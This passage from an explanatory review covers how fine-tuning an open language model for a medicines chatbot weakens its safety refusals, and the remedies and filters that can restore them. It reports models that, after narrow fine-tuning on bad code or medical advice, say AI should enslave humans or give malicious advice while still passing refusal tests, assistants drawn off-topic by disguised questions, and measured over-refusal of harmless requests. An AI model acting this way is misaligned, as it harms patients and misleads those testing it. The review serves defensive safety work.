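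Several of the results above fit this view. Paramkusham's models changed little after legal training. Half of the medical models in Nakao and Takemoto's test were no less safe than the models they were built from. Even the alarming experiments often used examples that researchers had deliberately selected or written, and 100 randomly selected Alpaca examples did much less harm.

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind *DataShield*, disputes the conclusion with results from three models, seven specific tasks and two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. In the approximation given earlier, a learning rate ten times as large makes the effect of each training step on refusals ten times as large. At the higher rate, all three models lost much more safety on most of the tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning,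 became substantially worse even at the lower rate.

The higher learning rate usually also made the models more accurate at their tasks. A builder who tries several settings and keeps the most accurate model will therefore tend to choose one with weaker refusals, and could not detect this from the accuracy figures. After fine-tuning on the seven tasks, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 59.23% of requests on average, even though the researchers had mixed in a small random selection of safety examples.

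*DataRx* suggests that Eiras and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion because they used safer starting models and cautious learning rates. If so, the two results are compatible. A well-aligned model trained at a low learning rate on a task with short, fixed answers will probably keep most of its refusals, but it may not if any of those conditions changes. The clinic can meet the first two conditions but not the third, because its patients ask open questions and need full answers. A low learning rate also doesn't guarantee that refusals will hold. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a single pass through Alpaca still raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, though that was a full fine-tune on general instructions.

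### When the domain data contain bad advice

The domain data discussed so far were harmless, but when domain data are wrong, the effects may spread far beyond the subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked open questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

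They called the effect emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task changed the model's character broadly. The effect disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases in some models.

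Bad medical advice, which is closer to a clinic's work than code is, produces the effect too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports recklessly. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and almost all their answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a small model with 0.5 billion parameters.

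In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many features, each active on only a small part of all text, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. One feature that stood out was most active, in pretraining text, on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

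The base model learned from internet text that includes many villains, swindlers and quacks, and it can imitate them. When the clinic's fine-tuning data contains bad advice, imitating such a character helps the model predict that data, so training strengthens the imitation and makes the model more likely to say other things the character would say. These can include harmful statements that appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data, because the model learned them in pretraining.

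The clinic is unlikely to come close to these conditions by mistake. The medical experiments used training sets made up entirely of bad advice, whereas a pharmacist's collection might contain a few outdated doses among thousands of sound answers. When the OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared only once a substantial share were wrong. The risk is greater for a company that takes its training data from old support logs or an online health forum and has no expert to check it.

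Such a company could also overlook the result. Betley and colleagues' model still refused most openly harmful requests, and it refused them far more often than a model trained to comply with them. A chatbot that has started to give malicious advice in answer to innocent questions could therefore pass a test that only counts refusals.

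## Ways to keep or restore safety when fine-tuning

A builder can protect a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests when deciding whether to fine-tune, when preparing the data, during training and afterwards. Each remedy may reduce accuracy on the task and may also make the chatbot refuse harmless questions. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy more often than the unnecessary refusals, although such a refusal could leave one of the clinic's worried parents without help.

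### Deciding whether to fine-tune

Before fine-tuning a downloaded model, a clinic should test it with a good system prompt and retrieval from its approved leaflets, since neither can weaken the refusals trained into the model.

But safety rules in a prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put a written safety policy in the system prompt of three general assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Across four sets of harmful requests, two plain and two adversarial, the average rate of unsafe answers fell by 11 to 16 percentage points. But the share of harmless requests the models answered in XSTest, many of which merely sound dangerous, also fell by 9 to 23 points. If the clinic can't write a prompt that avoids this, it has a reason to consider fine-tuning.

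### Choosing the training data

Some of the pharmacists' answers will weaken refusals more than others, so the clinic could leave the worst ones out. *DataShield* describes a filter that ranks training examples by how likely they are to weaken refusals and drops those at the top. The builder still has to decide how many to drop, and no fixed share suited every model tested. That is unsurprising, since the same Alpaca examples had done far more damage to Llama 3.1 8B than to Llama 3 8B.

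Such a filter would also tend to remove examples the clinic wants to teach from, such as long answers to open-ended questions. It might also remove the overdose questions that the original model refuses, which are the ones the clinic most wants its chatbot to answer. Filtering suits a company with a large, mixed collection that would still have enough examples afterwards. The clinic has only a few thousand, so it would do better to use the ranking to choose which answers a pharmacist should recheck.

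The opposite approach is to add safety examples to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) added harmful requests paired with safe answers, so that the loss rises if the model becomes less likely to give those answers.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, reran this method on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters while fine-tuning them on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts. For Llama 3 8B, the safety examples cut harmful answers from 53.1% to 15.4%, but accuracy on the medical questions fell from 95.2% to 74.1%. The other three models lost 10 to 23 points of accuracy. These losses may be exaggerated, because Peng and colleagues had a competing method and may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors would.

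The form of the safety examples matters too. Eiras and colleagues proposed writing them in the same format as the task data. If all the clinic's safety examples are blunt requests for help with weapons, and all its other examples are messages from patients, the model could learn to refuse blunt requests and answer anything that sounds like a patient. Wang and colleagues saw models use shortcuts of this kind. The clinic's safety examples should therefore look like patients' messages and have the same system prompt as its other examples. For example, a message might ask how to get more of a sedative than the doctor prescribed.

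Mixing a few randomly chosen safety examples into the fine-tuning data may not be enough to keep a model safe. In *DataRx*, this did not preserve Llama 3 8B's refusals.

### Turning written rules into training data

The clinic may have no safety examples, but it will have rules, such as never telling a patient to double a missed dose. Wu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, designed PolicyAlign, a three-step method for training a model directly on such rules.

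First, a strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would break it. The researchers suggest a leading commercial model for this.

Second, the builder selects the most useful requests. The model answers each request twice, once as it normally would and once with the policy in its input. The score of a request x is

s(x) = ℓ(own answer) − ℓ(answer with the policy)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer when it can't see the policy. Suppose this average is −0.3 for the model's own answer and −1.5 for the answer with the policy. The score is 1.2, so the policy makes a large difference. If the second average were −0.4, the score would be 0.1, and training on this request would teach the model very little. The builder keeps the requests with the highest scores.

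Third, the model writes an answer without the policy in its input. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a fixed copy that has the policy in its input.

Nobody has to write example answers, because the copy with the policy supplies the target. The comparison also covers the whole answer, so in principle it could teach care over doses, which a refusal at the start of an answer can't provide.

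The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why the researchers preferred this method to the alternatives. "Example answers" here means ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers written to fit the policy.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Average score on three ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Trained on example answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
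| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

Training on example answers made the model nearly as safe as PolicyAlign did, but the model lost more ability and refused more harmless requests. The models with 3 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. PolicyAlign also reduced the share of harmless requests that each of the three models answered, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues report that the method also works for medical, legal and financial policies. So far the evidence comes from its inventors. Their main tests started from general assistants, so they don't show how the method works when combined with fine-tuning on pharmacists' answers. The researchers also warn that the generated requests vary in quality, especially for new or specialised risks, so a pharmacist should read them before the clinic uses them.

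### Limiting change during training

If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a builder might protect refusals by holding those tokens in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues turned this into a loss function for fine-tuning:

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p_aligned is the model as the builder received it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). βₜ controls how strongly the loss keeps p close to p_aligned at token position t, and the builder sets it higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

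To see the effect, let ρ be the ratio of the two probabilities, which shows how far training has already raised the probability of a token. Differentiating the loss shows that each training step pushes the token upwards with a strength of

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

relative to ordinary fine-tuning. At the start ρ is 1, so w is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once the probability of a token has risen tenfold, w is 0.02 if β is 2 and 0.89 if β is 0.1. Learning therefore almost stops at the opening of the answer, while the later tokens remain free to change.

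To use this method, the clinic would need only a modified loss function and a copy of the original model. But it may want some replies to open differently. Suppose the downloaded model begins its reply to a parent's overdose question with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "How" 5% of the time, and the pharmacist's answer begins "How many tablets". Raising "How" to 50% is a tenfold increase, and the loss limits that change as strongly as it would limit a change towards a harmful answer, so the method preserves unwanted refusals as well as wanted ones.

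Peng and colleagues' own method limits both the weights and the internal states. It starts with a set of harmful requests that the original model refuses. Let the columns of X be the inputs that these requests produce at one layer, and let W be that layer's weights. The researchers compute a matrix Π that removes from any weight change ΔW the directions that X uses most. As a result,

(W + ΔWΠ)X ≈ WX

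so the layer processes those requests almost as it did before. To limit the internal states, the researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, mostly harmful requests that the model refuses. They then add a penalty to the loss whenever the features associated with refusal drift from their original values.

The paper argues that neither limit is enough alone, because a layer's output can change through its weights or its inputs. For the same text, a layer's inputs can change only if earlier weights have changed, so the argument applies to methods that leave some weights free to change, as this one does.

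After fine-tuning on PubMedQA, the four models gave harmful answers to 7% to 15% of requests with both limits in place, compared with 47% to 61% without them. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in three models. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.5% to 90.7%, probably more because the ordinary fine-tuning run went poorly than because the method improved accuracy. For Gemma-2-9B, two of the rival methods produced fewer harmful answers. The protection weakened at higher learning rates, with the harmfulness rate rising from 35% to 68%. Peng and colleagues give no over-refusal figures alongside these results. Training a sparse autoencoder would also be difficult for a clinic.

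Another reason for caution about methods of this kind is that success in their inventors' tests is evidently a weak guide to how they will do elsewhere. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, reran many published remedies on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Seven of the training-time methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over to other families of models, including AsFT, the strongest rival overall in Peng and colleagues' tests. Another training-time method, SafeGrad, did well, raising the average refusal rate of a version of Llama 3.1 8B specialised for law from 51.9% to 93.6%. However, the original model's rate was only 80.3%, and some of the extra refusals may have been unwarranted. So far, Peng and colleagues' method has been tested only by Peng and colleagues.

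### Restoring the parent model's refusal direction

If the clinic has already fine-tuned its model and found that refusals have weakened, it can try to repair the weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SPECTRA. The clinic finds the refusal direction, r, in the parent model, as Arditi and colleagues did, and uses it to change the weights of the fine-tuned model.

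The first step finds the part of a layer that is most active on harmful requests. The builder runs such requests through the fine-tuned model, collects the outputs WX of a weight matrix W, and uses a standard decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs are largest. If these directions form the columns of U, the matrix Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of any output that lies along them and discards the rest. (This Π keeps what harmful requests use, whereas Peng and colleagues' Π removes it.)

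The second step amplifies the refusal direction within that part:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

For an input that used to produce the output h, the layer now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The repair adds refusal signal in proportion to rᵀΠh, the amount already present in the selected part of the output. If α is 0.1 and this amount is 10 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, the repair adds 1 to the first and 0.1 to the second. It requires no training and doesn't change the model's speed.

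In a simplified version of the method, the parent model's direction worked much better than the fine-tuned model's own. On a medical version of Llama 2, the parent's direction reduced the success rate of one automated adversarial attack from 31% to 4%, while the model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. The researchers traced the weakened refusals mainly to earlier layers, which passed on a weaker signal. The repair amplifies this signal without changing those layers.

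They tested the full method on five publicly available models, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

| Model | Harmful answers in its domain, before | After | Adversarial success, before | After | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, legal | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, financial | 8.5% | 7.0% | 62% | 47% | +0.1 points |
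| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, financial | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% | +1.3 points |

The medical models improved considerably, and the financial Gemma model improved most. The financial Llama model hardly improved on financial requests, with a difference of two requests out of 142. All three Llama models had already refused every plain request in a general test, so the repair could help them only with domain-specific and adversarial requests.

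Accuracy on medical exams did not change. On the legal and financial tests, it rose or fell by at most about three points, though the financial Gemma model lost five points on a general test of yes-or-no questions.

The false-refusal figures look better than they should because Chhabra and colleagues measured them on 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied the harmless side of the refusal direction. Few of these instructions sound dangerous, so a repaired model could pass this test and still refuse to discuss an overdose. The repair may also be less selective than its design suggests. In the Llama models, the "part most active on harmful requests" included between half and three quarters of all dimensions. The researchers chose the settings separately for each model, and a clinic would have to do the same. Nobody else has yet published a test of the method,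 and its inventors have tried it only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### A detachable patch

Han and Takahashi (2026) take a similar approach in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Their update, λ v vᵀ W, has the same form as SPECTRA's without the first step, and each layer gets its own direction v. They package the result as a small adapter that fits any model fine-tuned from the same parent. A builder can attach it in seconds and remove it if it does more harm than good.

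The researchers tested the method on public models that other people had fine-tuned, which is a fairer test than repairing their own. Three judge models labelled the answers, and a higher score is better in every column.

| Parent model | Variants patched | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
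| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

This patch is one of the few remedies that anyone has tested above 10 billion parameters, and at that size it increased over-refusal more than it improved safety. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B variants also became worse overall, which is not visible in the averages. Part of the increase in over-refusal came from the harmless examples used to compute the direction. When the researchers replaced these with Alpaca instructions, two models that had been refusing more harmless requests began to refuse fewer.

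Even the direction of the change in safety is open to doubt. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and Han and Takahashi found that relying on one judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a measured loss. Chhabra and colleagues used a single classifier for most of their safety results, so the same caution applies to those.

### A library of repairs and a case like the clinic's

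SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues built at Lexsi Labs, is a collection of other people's methods with a common set of tests. It includes repairs that need no further training. The simplest, task arithmetic, takes the difference between the weights of a model before and after safety training and adds some of it to the fine-tuned model:

θ′ = θ_tuned + α (θ_aligned − θ_base)

Another, SafeMerge, adjusts only those layers that seem to have drifted from safe behaviour.

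One of their case studies closely resembles the clinic's plan. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations, then tried three repairs, choosing a suitable strength for each.

| Version | Harmful requests refused, HarmBench | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
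| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench. The result of a repair depends heavily on its strength. When the researchers applied task arithmetic at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The case study doesn't report over-refusal, but Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMerge raised false refusals by 11 to 19 points on their own five models. They were also testing a competitor, but a clinic could not ignore an increase of that size.

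Seth and colleagues allow free use of their library for research, evaluation, education and audit but require a separate licence for commercial use, so the clinic would need to check which terms apply to it.

Restoring refusals does not improve the answers that the model is supposed to give. SPECTRA's medical Llama model refused more harmful requests after the repair, but its score on a medical exam stayed at 41.7%. In another of SafeTune's case studies, a lending assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions refused 97.5% of harmful requests after repair, more than it had before fine-tuning. Yet in tests for unfair lending, 83.3% of its responses still gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 66.7% in the original model.

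### The clinic's choice, step by step

The clinic has an open model, its own training data and little money, so it can use the cheaper remedies at every stage. A sensible order would be:

1. Test the downloaded model with a system prompt and the approved leaflets. If the pharmacists are happy with its answers and it doesn't turn away patients who ask about overdoses, stop there.
2. Otherwise, put every training question to the model and mark those it refuses. Keep these questions in the data, but check that the pharmacists' replies to them are careful ones.
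3. Add safety examples that look like patients' messages, using the clinic's written rules to generate them if there are none. Add harmless questions that sound alarming as well, with proper answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse them all.
4. Train a low-rank adapter at a low learning rate and save several versions. Choose between them on harmful answers, unnecessary refusals and the pharmacists' marks for correctness.
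5. If the best version still answers too many harmful requests, try a repair such as SPECTRA or SafeMerge at several strengths, starting low. Repeat all three measurements each time, with overdose questions among the harmless ones.
6. If no version does well on all three, remove the adapter and go back to the original model with its prompt and leaflets.

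## Instructions, topic limits and filters around the model

A clinic that goes back to the original model, or keeps a fine-tuned one that still answers some harmful requests, has to rely on guardrails. It can write safety instructions, limit the topics the chatbot discusses and the documents it searches, and run separate programs that check messages and answers. A builder can add all of these to any model, including a closed one, and change them in an afternoon. But every guardrail fails sometimes, and because harmful messages are rare, most of what the checking programs flag will be harmless.

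### One message through every layer

Suppose a mother writes to the clinic's chatbot: "My three-year-old son has got into my codeine. How many tablets would be dangerous?"

An input filter checks the message before the chatbot receives it. These filters are usually small language models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, and the clinic's software acts when the estimate passes a threshold. The message may well score high, because somebody planning to hurt a child could ask the same question. If it gets through, a topic check decides whether it concerns medicines. This message does, but a question about a tenancy agreement would have received a fixed reply that the clinic wrote in advance.

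The search program then looks for relevant passages only in the clinic's approved leaflets. This restriction matters because a model will use harmful information in its input even if it never learned that information in training.

Next, the model receives the system prompt, the leaflet passage and the message. It should tell the mother to call the emergency number or the poison centre now. If it writes instead that a couple of tablets should be fine, only the output filter can still stop the answer. Output filters are better at catching abuse than calm, polite sentences that are wrong.

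When any of these checks flags a problem, the software sends a fixed reply or transfers the conversation to a person. At that hour there may be no pharmacist on duty to take over, and for this family only a wrong answer would be worse than a fixed reply of "I can't help with that."

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Written rules work well against plain harmful requests and much less well against adversarial ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B with a safety policy in its system prompt gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the plain requests, but to 33% and 43% of the requests in two adversarial sets.

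*PsychoSafe* (2026) tests a system prompt for psychologically informed refusals. On XSTest, the prompt raised the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised its refusal rate for harmless requests from 13.2% to 24.0%.

Much newer models also need other guardrails. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluated 18 chatbots in conversations with teenagers about mental health, with and without a system prompt written for teenage users. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 44.3% of its ratings on medical and therapeutic boundaries without the prompt, and two chatbots still failed 27.7% and 30.8% of theirs with it. The scoring was strict, since a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any branch of the conversation.

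### Keeping a general model to one purpose

A system prompt can also tell a model to stick to its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works, using 21 system prompts that each turned a general model into a single-purpose assistant, such as a bank helper or a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt included examples and described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist attempts to override the rules, and how to reply to requests outside its purpose.

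Each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose, which a language model wrote and three people checked. It also received 3,351 factual exam questions outside its purpose, on subjects from astronomy to law. A language model reworded every exam question to sound like part of the assistant's job without changing what it asked for. For example, a fractions exercise could become a question about a figure in a compliance audit. The researchers repeated all this in Chinese and Hindi.

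They combined the results into one score,

S = 2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of suitable questions that the assistant accepts and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. An assistant that answers everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. For Llama-3.3 70B in English, A was 99.6% and R was 37.0%, the average of 69.7% and 4.2%, which gives a score of 53.9.

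| Model (English) | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B, thinking | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
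| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, thinking | 99.3% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 3.8 |

The main comparison included 12 open models from six families. On average, they answered 30% of the plain off-topic questions and 74% of the disguised ones. The paper's abstract names Mistral 24B as one of the strongest models, but the thinking version of Qwen-3 30B did better. Mistral also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. The best closed models did far better than most open ones, though all the closed models date from 2025 or earlier and now have successors.

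Answering one disguised question made a chatbot more likely to answer others. An assistant for staff questions, built on Llama-3.3 70B, refused 68.9% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 2.8% after it had answered one.

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that only add text after the user's message. One is a reminder to concentrate on the system prompt. In English, this raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0 and that of the ordinary Qwen-3 30B from 65.1 to 91.9. But Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.9 to 51.2, because it accepted only 37% of suitable questions, half as many as before. With Mistral 24B, the reminder helped in English, but in Hindi it cut the share of suitable questions accepted from 67% to 19%. The other remedy is an instruction to reduce the message to its shortest form before answering. In English, it helped Llama-3.3 70B most, raising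 its score from 53.9 to 77.3, and again lowered Gemma's. A clinic could try either remedy in a few minutes, but it would have to test the result in every language its patients use.

A longer system prompt had a similar trade-off. When the researchers gave Mistral 24B six of its eight paragraphs of instructions instead of one, the share of disguised questions it refused rose from 7% to 84%, but the share of suitable questions it accepted fell from 91% to 78%.

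An assistant that answers forbidden but harmless questions can apparently still refuse dangerous ones, although the researchers argue that such an assistant has lost control and that its other safeguards may fail too. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical requests to 15 models, on subjects such as deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and drug interactions. Llama-3.1 8B, which was close to the bottom in *OffTopicEval*, gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of them.

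A topic limit helps the clinic mainly by keeping the chatbot away from subjects nobody has tested it on. It offers little protection against the most dangerous questions, because a request about poisoning someone with their own tablets is a question about medicines and so falls within the limit.

### How a filter learns what to flag

A filter model learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe building one for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, 1,012 of them medical, and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless requests around each term. Other models wrote answers and refusals. Three language models from different companies then sorted every example into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless, and the researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category.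 They added general examples from public collections and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 56,653 examples. It can classify a request alone or together with its answer.

The researchers compared filters by their F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged texts that are harmful and R is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. These are the results for the medical part of their test:

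| Filter | F1, medical requests | F1, medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Azure | 21.7% | 4.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 38.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| WildGuard | 81.0% | 62.8% |
| ExpGuard | 91.2% | 86.2% |

OpenAI's filter scored 79.0% on a public test of general harms such as hate and violence, but almost nothing on the test discussed here. A filter trained on abuse and threats has nothing to detect in a technical request for help misleading a doctor about a scan, because the request contains neither.

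ExpGuard's lead is probably smaller in practice. Its test questions came from the same process as its training data. The only experts who checked the labels work in banking and reviewed the financial part, so the medical labels depend on the three language models. When Choi and colleagues retrained the filter without the specialised examples, its overall score on requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but its score on answers hardly changed (92.7% to 92.0%). Specialised examples therefore seem to help a filter more with technical questions than with answers.

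Two of the 13 categories would also cause problems for the clinic. The category for unqualified professional advice could cover much of what a medicines chatbot is meant to do. The misinformation category could catch a wrong dose only if the filter had learned the correct one.

### Published rates of misses and false alarms

An F1 score doesn't show whether a filter misses too much or flags too much. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured the two errors separately by running filters on about 200 examples, half of them harmful, from each of several public test sets. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful examples and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful examples in a test set that covers 14.

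A builder could also ask a general model to do the filtering, but the results varied widely. Llama-3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless examples, while OLMo-2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, missing 19.4% of the harmful examples and flagging 9.7% of the harmless ones. Every dedicated filter had a lower false alarm rate than the six open general models' average of 32.9%.

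ShieldGemma performed quite differently in *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on requests, written-out reasoning and answers. It wrongly blocked safe content much more often than it let harmful content through. Because a filter's error rates depend so much on the test set, the clinic can't rely on published rates and needs to test each candidate on its own patients' messages.

Checking the answer as well as the question can reduce false alarms, because a frightening question often has a safe answer. *Safe responses matter* (2026) applies this idea to models that also accept images. On the paper's own test set, its filter kept both misses and false refusals below 10%, while one rival rejected everything. In the case of the mother's message, such a filter could let through the advice to call the poison centre, which a filter that checked only her question might have blocked.

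### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that 0.1% of the clinic's 50,000 monthly conversations are harmful, which makes 50. A filter that catches 90% of them gives 45 true alarms and misses five. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,950 conversations, it also gives about 500 false alarms. The probability that a flagged conversation is really harmful is then

45 / (45 + 500) ≈ 8%

or about one in twelve. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each alarm, the filter creates about 27 hours of work a month.

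The 1% in this example is lower than the published false-alarm rates, but those come from test sets full of borderline cases, so the clinic's rate should be lower than the published ones. A 1% rate per message also produces a higher rate per conversation. If each patient writes five messages and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which would mean about 2,400 affected conversations a month.

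Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Hu expresses the choice as an average cost per message,

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, F the false-alarm rate, M the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. Take two of the general models that Hu tested as filters. Qwen2.5 32B had an F of 18.6% and an M of 8.7%, and OLMo-2 7B had 9.8% and 54.1%. With π at 0.1%, OLMo is the cheaper choice unless one miss is as bad as about 194 false alarms, even though it misses more than half of the harmful messages. A clinic might well put the cost of a missed poisoning higher than that, but it should decide on a number before it chooses a filter.

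A person can also check the cases a filter is least certain about. When Hu sent the least certain half to a reviewer, Qwen2.5 32B's error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. Half of the clinic's conversations would be 25,000 a month, so the clinic could have a person check only those with scores in a small band around the threshold.

### When two filters miss the same message

A second filter seems an obvious way to reduce misses. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on the same messages, together they still miss 10%. For two such filters whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

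0.01 + 0.09ρ

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, over five times the figure for independent filters. An alarm from either filter also counts, so the false alarms could double to about 1,000 a month.

Figures in *ExpGuard* show how strongly filters' errors can overlap. The researchers ran four existing filters on all 2,275 requests in their test set. All four judged 61.5% of the requests correctly, and at least three failed on 14.4%. These results imply an average error rate of at most about 26%. If the errors were independent, three or more filters would have failed together on no more than about 6% of the requests, less than half the actual share. Two of the four were versions of the same filter, Aegis-Guard, which must explain some of the overlap. Wrong labels may explain some too, because every good filter will appear to fail on a request that the researchers mislabelled.

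Filters of different kinds may overlap less. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares a word list used to clean pretraining data with three filter models. Their agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Low agreement doesn't prove that their misses are independent, since the two kinds of filter partly target different things. Still, the clinic would probably gain more from combining an input filter with an output filter from another developer than from running two versions of Llama Guard on the same message.

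### The model behind the filter

A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model remains just as inclined to give a harmful answer, and the number that reach patients depends on how many it writes. Li, Sun and colleagues found unsafe answers to 1.6% of their medical requests from Llama-3.1 8B and to 61.2% from a medical version of it, UltraMedical. An output filter that catches 90% of unsafe answers would reduce these rates to 0.16% and 6.1%. Behind the same filter, the medical version would still give 38 times as many unsafe answers. (Nakao and Takemoto's robot test had ranked the UltraMedical models as safer than their parents, which is another reason to test a model on the job it will do.)

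Some harmful tendencies never reach a filter's threshold. If a chatbot tends to go along with patients who have decided to stop a medicine they need, each answer may sound sympathetic and reasonable. A filter that checks one answer at a time has little to flag, and none of the standard categories of harm describes the problem well.

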